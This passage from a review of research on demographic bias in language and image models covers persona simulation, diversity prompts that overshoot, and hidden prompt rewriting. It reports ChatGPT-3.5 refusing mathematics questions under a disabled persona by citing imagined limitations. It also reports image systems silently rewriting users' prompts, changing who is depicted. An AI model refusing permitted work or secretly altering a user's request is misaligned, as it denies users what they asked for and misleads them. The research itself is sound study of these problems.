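| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.2 |

The men and women have the same average rating, but the women's ratings vary much more, with a standard deviation of 1.7 compared with 0.5 for the men. Suppose a model answers as a woman and picks 2 half the time and 3 the other half. Its average matches the women's exactly, but it never gives a 1 or a 5, the ratings that three of the four women chose.

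To catch such errors, the researchers used the earth mover's distance, which counts how many steps the ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Turning the women's ratings into the men's takes one step per person. The largest possible distance is four steps, so the similarity score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4} = 0.75.$$

In this example, Llama replaced a split among women with near unanimity, though eight people are too few to show what men and women in general think of the comment.

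### When naming a group helps

If only the average matters, a lack of variety can be an advantage. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates for 120 comments with ratings from at least 50 members of the relevant group. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' ratings.

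A biased model can estimate a group's average opinion more accurately than a few of the group's members can, because a randomly chosen member's rating is right on average but noisy. If opinions within the group have variance V, the average of k randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of V/k. A model's expected squared error is b² + v, where b is its bias and v is the variance of its own answers. Suppose 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. Then V is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of four members has an error of 0.06. A model that always answers 60% is 20 points too high, but its error is only 0.2² = 0.04.

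These models were estimating a percentage, which is easier than producing the range of answers a group's members would give. Much of their accuracy may also come from judging how toxic people in general would find a comment. Amin and colleagues separated that general skill from sensitivity to differences between groups and found that human raters still did better under some conditions.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested more directly whether naming the group helps. They compared the predictions of 23 open models with each group's ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people. When the prompt named no group, most models matched white raters better than Black or Asian ones. Naming the group improved the overall score of 10 of the 11 models without instruction training, and on average it helped with every gender and racial group.

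In instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, naming the group improved results for men and white people but worsened them for women, Asian people and Black people. The effects were small. On a score from 0 to 1, the largest average loss was 0.087, for Black women's ratings of offensiveness.

Naming any group seems to have made the models predict more offence. Black raters found the comments 0.05 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the word "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Where naming a group helped, it often did so by correcting a general error. For instance, the models underestimated how polite people find workplace emails, so raising the models' ratings brought them closer to almost everyone's.

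### Exaggerated differences between groups

Larger and more recent models can roughly match a whole population's answers while distorting those of the groups within it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey as people with specified demographics. When the prompt asked for probabilities, the overall distribution of simulated American answers came close to the real one.

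No model predicted individual respondents' answers better than a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. This is a demanding comparison, because the table can only be made after someone has run the survey.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

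$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Flattening within groups also raises this share (η²), although Chen and colleagues present such results as the opposite of flattening, because the differences between groups grow. For example, if the variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, the group explains 10% of the variation. Reducing the variance within groups to 1 raises this to 50%, even though no group's average has changed.

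Some of the exaggeration could come from asking the model for a single answer. If 60% of a group holds a view, the best guess for each member is that view, so a simulation built from best guesses makes the group unanimous. This can't explain all of the exaggeration, because Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated about as much when it gave probabilities. It also exaggerated more than Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model.

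Models don't always exaggerate differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often simulated very similar answers for groups whose members answer quite differently. The most extreme exaggeration in the American data involved political views, so whether a model exaggerates or understates a difference may depend on how strongly it associates the question with the group.

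Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared small open models before and after further training. Personas affected the trained versions more strongly, but these versions sometimes matched human surveys less well. Recalibrating them, by adjusting the temperature to make their probabilities less extreme, removed most of this loss. It didn't correct errors in how the groups ranked, such as which one agrees most with a statement.

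### Reasoning that gets worse under a persona

Assigning a persona can also change answers that have nothing to do with identity. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told four models to take on one of 19 personas and gave them 24 tests in subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. Of its errors as a disabled person, 58% were refusals to answer that cited supposed limitations of the persona. Yet when asked directly, it responded that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

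The instructions may have encouraged this, since one told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which invites assumptions about what the person can do. But the able-bodied persona had the same instructions, so the difference reflects the model's assumptions about disabled people. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions didn't help. ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant overall drop as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

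This effect shows the clearest signs of shrinking. Gupta and colleagues found a significant drop on at least one test for 80% of personas with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and all personas with the November version, but only 42% with GPT-4-Turbo. *From Single to Societal* (2025) reports that accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was fairly stable across personas. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best and worst gender personas were 2.2 percentage points apart. However, gender had been one of the milder cases in ChatGPT-3.5, so that gap is weak evidence about the disability and religion personas that did worst in 2023. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

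## When a general request for diversity overshoots

Someone who wants pictures of varied doctors can describe each one or add "diverse" to the prompt. Adding "diverse" is a diversity instruction, a request for varied or fair depiction that doesn't specify which person should have which attribute. A model can fail to follow "Black woman doctor", but anyone can check the result by looking at the picture. "Diverse doctors" is harder to check because it could mean half women, the same share of women as in the medical profession, or just fewer white men. It is also unclear whose attributes should change when a picture contains a doctor and a nurse, or whether the instruction still applies to a council of medieval bishops. A model that gets these choices wrong may overcorrect, producing the opposite skew or people who don't fit the context.

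The defaults that users hope to correct with a general request for diversity have been slow to change. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures from prompts that named an occupation but no gender. Men made up 77% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 70% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, after peaking at 81% in a version between them.

### "Irrespective of their gender"

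An early test of diversity instructions was ENTIGEN, a set of 246 prompts from Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* To a prompt such as "a photo of a lawyer", they added "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". This states a principle and describes nothing visible. As a control, they added irrelevant maxims such as "if honesty is the best policy". They ran the prompts on minDALL·E, DALL·E-mini and Stable Diffusion, and measured the gender imbalance across occupations k as

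$$D = \frac{\sum_k |m_k - w_k|}{\sum_k (m_k + w_k)}$$

where m_k and w_k are the numbers of pictures showing men and women. A score of 0 means an even split in every occupation, and 1 means that each occupation shows only one gender.

When CLIP labelled the images, the gender clause lowered the imbalance from 0.68 to 0.43 on minDALL·E, from 0.90 to 0.80 on DALL·E-mini and from 0.84 to 0.71 on Stable Diffusion. But the maxim "if compassion is the basis of morality" lowered it to 0.71 on DALL·E-mini, more than the gender clause did, so some of the effect may come from adding any unusual clause to the prompt. CLIP also agreed with human raters on gender only 78% to 85% of the time, so the smaller changes could be labelling noise.

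The score D can't detect an overshoot because it doesn't record which gender is in the majority. If a generator switches from drawing only men to drawing only women, D stays at 1. Bansal and colleagues therefore calculated the signed difference as well, and found that the clause sometimes reversed the skew. For example, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini drew men when asked for a person wearing makeup.

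The clause could also make the pictures worse. Human raters checked Stable Diffusion's pictures for two professions and, on average, judged 8.5 out of nine to be good without the clause but only three with it. Stable Diffusion often drew several people when the prompt included the clause, and the raters left those pictures out of the imbalance score when they couldn't assign a gender.

It is unclear why the wording works. When the researchers removed "irrespective of their gender" from the clause, DALL·E-mini went back to generating women wearing makeup and male police officers. Yet the full phrase appeared only once in the training captions they searched. They warn that such clauses don't reliably produce varied pictures, and they don't recommend them as a practical remedy.

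### A CEO and an assistant in one picture

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested the same wording on DALL·E 3 in two-person scenes. Their Paired Stereotype Test asks for contrasting roles, such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". It combines 20 occupations stereotypically associated with men and 20 with women. A second set of prompts tests organisational power by pairing a senior and a junior role in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. Three human raters labelled each person as masculine or feminine.

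The stereotype score counts +1 for each person whose perceived gender fits the stereotype of the role and −1 for each person whose gender doesn't. If s is the share who fit, the average, multiplied by 100, is

$$SS = 100\,\big[s - (1 - s)\big] = 100\,(2s - 1).$$

A score of 0 means that half the people fit the stereotype, and a negative score means that most go against it. For occupations, DALL·E 3 scored 10.00 when it drew one person and 47.38 when it drew pairs, so the share of people who fit the stereotype rose from 55% to 74%.

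When DALL·E 3 drew single people, it leaned towards women whatever the job, despite its low score. It drew women in 75% of pictures for occupations associated with women and 65% for those associated with men. The low score is the average of +50 for the first group and −30 for the second. In pairs, it still drew women in about 73% of the roles associated with women, but it drew men in 75% of those associated with men.

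A hidden diversity instruction, which some companies add to prompts, could cause such a lean towards women, but Wan and Chang didn't test for one. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) also found that DALL·E 3 drew mostly women in four of five occupations when the prompt named no gender. In ten pictures per occupation, women made up 70% of CEOs and 60% of software engineers but only 30% of nurses.

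Wan and Chang then added a clause, adapted from ENTIGEN, saying that all individuals could hold either role regardless of their gender. For the ten most stereotyped occupations, the score fell from 92.00 to 26.00, so 63% of people still fit the stereotype. For organisational power, where the stereotype was weaker, the score fell from 18.98 to −11.12, so the share who fit went from 59% to 44%, past an even split.

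The reversal is small. A score of −11 is closer to balance than the original 19, and if the test used as many pictures as the main experiment on power (216), the score is only about two standard errors from zero. The stronger finding is that the clause's effect varies, so a user can't tell in advance whether it will correct too little or too much.

The researchers' fix, FairCritic, checks the pictures before correcting the prompt. DALL·E 3 draws several pictures for a prompt, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images examines them together for a gender pattern. If it finds one, it writes specific guidelines, which the program adds to the prompt for the next attempt. After at most one round of correction, the score was 2.00 for occupations and 5.09 for organisational power. Unlike a fixed clause, the correction can vary in strength with the size of the skew. However, FairCritic needs a batch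 of pictures, and it aims for an even split in every role.

DALL·E 3 is now an old model, and the closest newer evidence shows a different pattern. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, used 25 prompts from university lecture topics to generate 500 pictures with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. Pictures of groups were generally balanced and varied, while people shown alone were mostly male and light-skinned. But the study didn't contrast stereotyped roles as the Paired Stereotype Test does, so these generators might still draw a male CEO with a female assistant. It also didn't test diversity phrases.

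### Asking for a diverse batch, one picture at a time

A diversity instruction can overshoot even when each picture shows only one person. Raza and colleagues tested five generators on five occupations with plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office". They then asked for a single person and added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of women without and with these additions.

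| Generator | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 30 → 29 | 70 → 60 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

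This pilot study used about 500 pictures in total, and each percentage is based on only ten. Even ten women out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and the drop from 56% to 33% for FLUX's CEOs could easily be due to chance. The change from no women to ten out of ten for Grok-2's CEOs is too large to be explained that way.

The diversity instruction seems to have worked partly as a request for women and people of colour, regardless of who was already in the pictures. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women, while its nurses and teachers stayed all women. Only Imagen 4 drew many more male nurses. Under the instruction, Grok-2 also drew no white nurses, software engineers or teachers. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian.

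The wording probably made uniform results more likely. It asks for variety across a batch, but the published code requests each picture separately, so the generator has no access to the other nine. To produce an even split, it would have to choose each CEO's gender at random. If it instead picks the least stereotypical CEO each time, all ten pictures will show women.

A program can avoid this by planning the whole set at once. In *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), the user says what should vary, and a language model writes all the prompts for the set together. When shown pictures of people at a table with laptops and books, one participant wanted different laptops and camera angles, while another wanted people of different ethnicities. The word "diverse" alone would not have distinguished these requests.

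On four open generators, the method made pictures 2.3 times as varied in the way requested as repeated runs of the original prompt, while reducing their match to that prompt by less than 2%. It also worked on GPT Image 2, where it increased variety about 40% more than asking GPT-5.5 to write varied prompts. But the method rewards variety without checking whether the people it produces belong in the scene.

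### Diversity phrases and historical scenes

Images of historical events can be checked against records of who took part. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) uses such records to measure the kind of error that made Gemini's historical images notorious. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. Of these, 600 test race and 156 test gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the participants' race or gender using Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

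The researchers had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 draw each group, with and without a diversity phrase. One phrase asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other was a version of ENTIGEN's "irrespective" clause. The FairFace classifier then assigned every face to one of seven races. To measure how far the variety in a picture departs from history, DoFaiR averages

$$\frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{history}}}{7}$$

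over all pictures, where each r is a number of races. If everyone in a historical group was white and the picture shows people of three races, the divergence is 2/7, or about 29%.

The study's headline figures are a 181.66% increase in divergence and an 11.03% fall in factual accuracy, but the divergence figure depends heavily on doubtful data. It equals the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3, which are 50% and 63% for race and above 300% in both cases for gender. One of the DALL·E 3 gender rows has the same four scores as a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. The more reliable race results show a smaller increase in divergence but a slightly larger fall in accuracy, of about 13%.

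| DALL·E 3, race | Majority race: accuracy | Races present: accuracy | Average excess of races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of their skin color or races" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
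| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.1% | 62.9% | 1.6 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Each accuracy figure is the share of seven yes-or-no labels that match the historical record, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. A picture that shows the wrong majority race still gets five of the seven labels right, or 71%. Scores of 72% therefore suggest that few pictures made with a diversity phrase showed the right majority race.

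DALL·E 3 already added races that don't belong in the scene when the prompt contained no diversity phrase. Some of this excess must come from the FairFace classifier, which often confuses certain groups and can misclassify many faces in a crowd. Adding a diversity phrase increased the number of races shown in 55% of the race cases, and in 64% of those cases the picture also became less accurate. Classifier error is a harder explanation to apply to this increase, because FairFace labelled the pictures made both with and without the phrase.

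Wan and colleagues tried to fix the prompts with a language model before passing them to DALL·E 3. Telling the language model to think step by step could fail badly, because it might correctly infer that only men took part in an event and then plan how to add women. The researchers conclude that this approach failed, but in the race cases it brought accuracy close to the level measured without a diversity phrase.

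Giving the language model relevant Wikipedia passages worked better and produced more accurate pictures than the original prompts did. But the comparison favours this method, because it retrieved passages by the same process that had produced the benchmark's answers. The method would also help little with events whose participants nobody has documented.

A later benchmark, presented in *Beyond Overcorrection* by Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), tests whether generators vary people's gender and race only where the description allows it. The researchers used 20 open descriptions, such as "CEO", and 40 that they judged to fix a gender or race, such as "pope", and generated 100 pictures for each description. Precision falls when a generator adds groups that don't fit the description, and recall falls when it leaves out groups that could appear.

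Most of the nine generators, including DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3, had high precision and low recall, so their main problem was too little variety. Adobe Firefly added the most inappropriate variety but still had the best combined score, because it also left out the fewest groups. The combined score depends on the researchers' judgement of which groups belong, and some of their labels are questionable, such as listing "Olympic medal winner" among the descriptions with a fixed race.

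Friedrich and colleagues also tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering every image towards a random gender and race made CEOs more varied but also produced inappropriate images of popes. The other two methods first had a language model decide which attributes could vary. One then steered only those attributes, while the other wrote suitable ones into the prompt. Both improved precision and recall, and rewriting the prompt did best. A diversity instruction can therefore avoid overshooting if a separate step decides whether it applies.

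### An equity sentence in medical questions

General instructions can also make language models add demographic details to text. Some guidance on medical AI recommends telling models to consider diversity, equity and inclusion. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one such sentence to medical multiple-choice questions and counted how often the answers included race, sex, social situation or other demographic details that the question hadn't mentioned. They gave 47 models 500 questions from each of four collections, under four conditions, which produced 376,000 answers.

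The equity sentence raised the rate of added demographics from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the rate rose in all 47 models. A nonsense instruction of similar length left it at 0.7%, and a neutral sentence about evidence-based reasoning had little effect. In the median model, the rate was 18 times as high with the equity sentence as with the neutral one. The increase was therefore caused by the sentence's content rather than its length.

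Most of the additions (91%) were general statements about populations rather than invented facts about the patient, and 68% were accurate and left the answer unchanged. A sentence telling a model to consider disparities between groups is arguably a request for such statements. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the sentence was worded. The four leading commercial models averaged 49%, while models trained specifically for medicine averaged 19%. This difference fits the researchers' suggestion that models treat the sentence as a request for content.

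The harmful cases, in which the model attached an unstated attribute to the particular patient, were much rarer, at 0.71% of answers given with the equity sentence. In one example, a 40-year-old woman has a painless, growing swelling in the neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid and a normal result on a test for inflammation. When the prompt included a sentence about disparities affecting minorities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis. Under the other three conditions, it correctly chose silent thyroiditis.

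Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. According to the language models that judged the answers, the added demographics changed the chosen option in 2.4% of cases, almost always to a wrong one. If all of those answers would otherwise have been right, accuracy would have fallen by about 2.4 points, three times the actual drop. Some of them may have been wrong anyway, the equity sentence may have improved other answers, or the judges may have wrongly attributed some errors to the demographics mentioned alongside them.

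### When groups should be treated differently

The opposite instruction, to ignore group differences, can also go wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes Gemini recommending the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The paper tests language models for difference awareness, the ability to recognise when a difference between groups is relevant.

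The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and the same in the other half. For example, one question asks which groups a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to, and the correct answer is Reform Jews, not Presbyterians. Four sets test facts, such as law and employment statistics. The other four test value judgments, such as whether employers should try to hire more people from an underrepresented group, so someone with different values could reject the answer key.

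Two scores describe the results. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly treats the groups differently, out of the N that require it. Let F be the number on which it treats them differently when it should treat them the same. Then

$$\mathrm{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + F}.$$

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions where the difference matters, and wrongly does so in 200 questions where it doesn't. Its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 0.75. If an instruction to be unbiased reduces the counts to 300 and 50, CtxtAware rises to 0.86, but the model now misses 70% of the differences that matter.

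The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, which a model can pass by treating every group alike, but rarely reached 0.75 on either new score. Adding a sentence such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" lowered DiffAware on nearly every set for the three larger models tested with it. Some models changed their answers from correctly identifying women as overrepresented in an occupation to stating that neither gender was. Prompts encouraging models to recognise differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish groups where they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single prompt is likely to make a model distinguish groups only when appropriate.

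Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four value-based question sets with ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Their method has the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question in a separate step. Compared with four single-stage prompting methods, it had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

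That result is weaker than it looks, because a model can raise its DiffAware score by calling for different treatment more often, whether or not the situation warrants it. Llama 3 8B called for different treatment in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, although it was correct in only half. GPT-5.6 Luna called for it in 97% of the questions about hiring from underrepresented groups, but in only 11% of those about cultural appropriation. The models also had to answer in a single token, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could reason first.

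Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's decision in the first step with the correct one. This improved the final answers on hiring and cultural appropriation but made little difference on the two sets where the model has to pick the more harmful assumption or phrase.

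## How hidden prompt rewriting changes who is depicted

Some products add a diversity instruction when they rewrite a user's prompt, so a picture can reflect an instruction the user never typed. If the picture shows someone the user didn't ask for, the generator may have followed the rewritten prompt exactly.

### Prompts before and after rewriting

The prompt "a family" doesn't specify anyone's race, gender or age. DALL·E 3's rewriting step rewrote it to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of different races. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* gives this example and two of the others below. The Kim Jong-un example comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

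| Original prompt | Rewritten prompt, summarised | System |
|---|---|---|
| A family | East Asian mother, white father, Black girl, South Asian boy and Middle Eastern toddler at a picnic | DALL·E 3 |
| A couple | A man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset | Google's Imagen 4 |
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii | A political leader on a beach in Hawaii | DALL·E 3 |
| An opposition politician in Australia | A politician in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground | DALL·E 3 |

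For the family and the couple, rewriting filled in attributes that the user had left open. For example, it turned "a couple" into a man and a woman. These additions didn't contradict the original prompts. A user who wanted two men could ask for them, but this would work only if the rewriting step kept the request.

Rewriting can also remove or change something the user stated. OpenAI deletes the names of public figures to prevent misleading pictures, but when a Korean man's name becomes "a political leader", the prompt no longer implies that he is Korean or a man. For a prompt about Nelson Mandela, the replacement text kept his age and race. Rewrites intended to improve fairness can also change details. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewrite of "A doctor" as "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which loses the occupation and applies "diverse"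 to the place. None of these sources reports how often a commercial product changes a race or gender that the user typed, so the examples show only that rewriting can alter a request.

Prompt rewriting can add stereotypes to the text before the generator draws anything. It added a koala to a prompt for an Australian politician, and it turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into someone running along the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

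### OpenAI's changes to DALL-E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI caused part of DALL-E 2's demographic skew by filtering the training data, which created or amplified biases, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* gives 18 July 2022 as the date the company announced a further correction, this time in the finished product.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that a new technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", but doesn't explain how it worked. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. The announcement gives no percentages, so the increase could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

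Some users tested for hidden prompt rewriting by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text. They reported signs with demographic words they hadn't typed. If the system was adding such words to the end of the prompt, the generator could have drawn them as the sign's text. The pictures make this explanation plausible, but they can't show how often the system added words or which prompts it changed.

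OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT rewrote users' requests into more detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, following a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer gives a language model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned this instruction to produce more varied descriptions. The system card shows pictures for "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the tuning. OpenAI later counted mostly men among the people DALL·E 3 drew for open prompts, so whether the default skews male or female can depend on the prompts.

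OpenAI also reported that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases or go against the user's preferences. In one case, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings. In another, adding just the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as his ethnicity. Naming a group to increase diversity can therefore cause the same unrequested changes whether the rewriting step or the user does it.

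OpenAI knew of rewriting methods that came closer to its goals than the one it released. On an internal test of how well the system followed the company's guidelines, the released version scored 64.0, compared with 60.8 before tuning. Having a second language model revise the rewritten prompt raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI chose the simpler version because of speed and other practical trade-offs. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean the system handled 64% of prompts correctly.

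Much of what users believed about the exact instructions came from leaked text. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, discussed a leaked DALL·E 3 system prompt, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* described it as a complex set of rules. A version posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* contains instructions for the language model to specify the descent and gender of every person depicted and to avoid giving everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race.

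OpenAI has not confirmed that text. Its rule covers every picture with people, whereas the system card says that ChatGPT transforms a prompt only if the prompt lacks specific details. The broader rule would explain the Filipino man among the potatoes, and could also put the wrong people into historical scenes, the error Google's Gemini became known for. But the potato picture came from an early version, so it doesn't show which rule the released product followed.

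### How often rewriting adds "traditional"

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested what happens when a prompt names a country. The study used DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro) to draw people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities. This produced 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of country, activity and generator.

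Overall, 28.4% of the pictures showed traditional clothing. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Of the jogging and soccer pictures, 15.9% showed someone taking part in unsuitable clothes. Google's newer generator showed traditional clothing slightly less often than DALL·E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but unsuitable clothing more often (18.2% against 13.6%).

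OpenAI's API returned DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts. The prompt for a Saudi couple cooking at home became one for a Middle Eastern couple in traditional Saudi attire, preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. Alsudais counted how often "traditional" appeared in the rewritten prompts for each activity.

| Activity | DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts with "traditional" | Pictures with traditional clothing, both generators |
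|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 88.46% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.10% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer | 4.33% | 23.3% |
| Working from home | 0.97% | 12.1% |

The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of the cooking prompts, but it can describe the food or the kitchen, so fewer of them may have asked for traditional clothes. The word also doesn't explain all the traditional clothing in the pictures. It rarely appeared in the soccer prompts, yet almost a quarter of the soccer pictures showed a player or spectator in such clothes.

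Among DALL·E 3's pictures with traditional clothing, 50.3% came from a rewritten prompt containing "traditional", compared with 16.6% of the other pictures. Part of this gap arises because cooking led to both more uses of the word and more traditional clothing. If the word had no effect within any activity, and traditional clothing was spread across activities as in the table, the two figures would still be about 39% and 22%. The remaining difference is consistent with rewriting adding traditional clothes, but a causal test would have to generate the same scene with and without the rewritten text.

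### The WORLDVIEW audit

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* reports such a test, run as part of a September 2026 audit. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". It repeats each one for 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, which makes 8,960 prompts including the originals. The prompts vary country and language but not gender or race, so the results can't show whether systems rewrite "a Black doctor" differently from "a white doctor".

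The researchers collected rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. To measure markedness, they compared the rewritten prompt for each country with the rewritten prompt for the same subject without a country:

$$\mathrm{CMS} = 1 - \cos(e_{\varnothing}, e_c)$$

Here e_∅ and e_c are vectors that represent the meaning of the two rewritten texts, without a country and with country c. A score of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, up to 0.47.

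Some of these differences are appropriate. The comparison also favours English-speaking countries, because the prompts without a country were all in English. Two rewrites of the same prompt can differ too, so part of each score, even the American one, may be unrelated to the country. The ranking still suggests that the systems treat the United States as closest to their default.

The second measure looks for flattening:

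$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the country. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. A country scores high if rewriting adds many words specific to it and puts them into prompts on many subjects.

Switzerland and Finland had the highest scores. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 with GPT-Image-1.5, and the three Swiss pairings were above 0.48 in every system. These scores came mostly from spread, which ranged from 77% to 96% for the two countries. The words were "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" for Switzerland, and "pine" and "birch" for Finland, even in prompts about politics and advertising. However, spread can be high without any single word appearing in nearly every prompt. If ten words each appeared independently in 20%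 of prompts, 89% would contain at least one.

The measure doesn't distinguish stereotypes from other repeated details, so the researchers also read the lists of distinctive words. The list for Mexico included "sombrero" and "mariachi", and the one for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx".

For the causal test, they gave original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open generators without a built-in rewriting step. They used English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated the flattening score from these descriptions. Rewriting raised the average from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. (These scores aren't comparable with those for the prompts, because they come from descriptions of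 pictures and cover only four countries.)

Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only in the pictures from rewritten prompts, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because bindis and dhotis were distinctive even with the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

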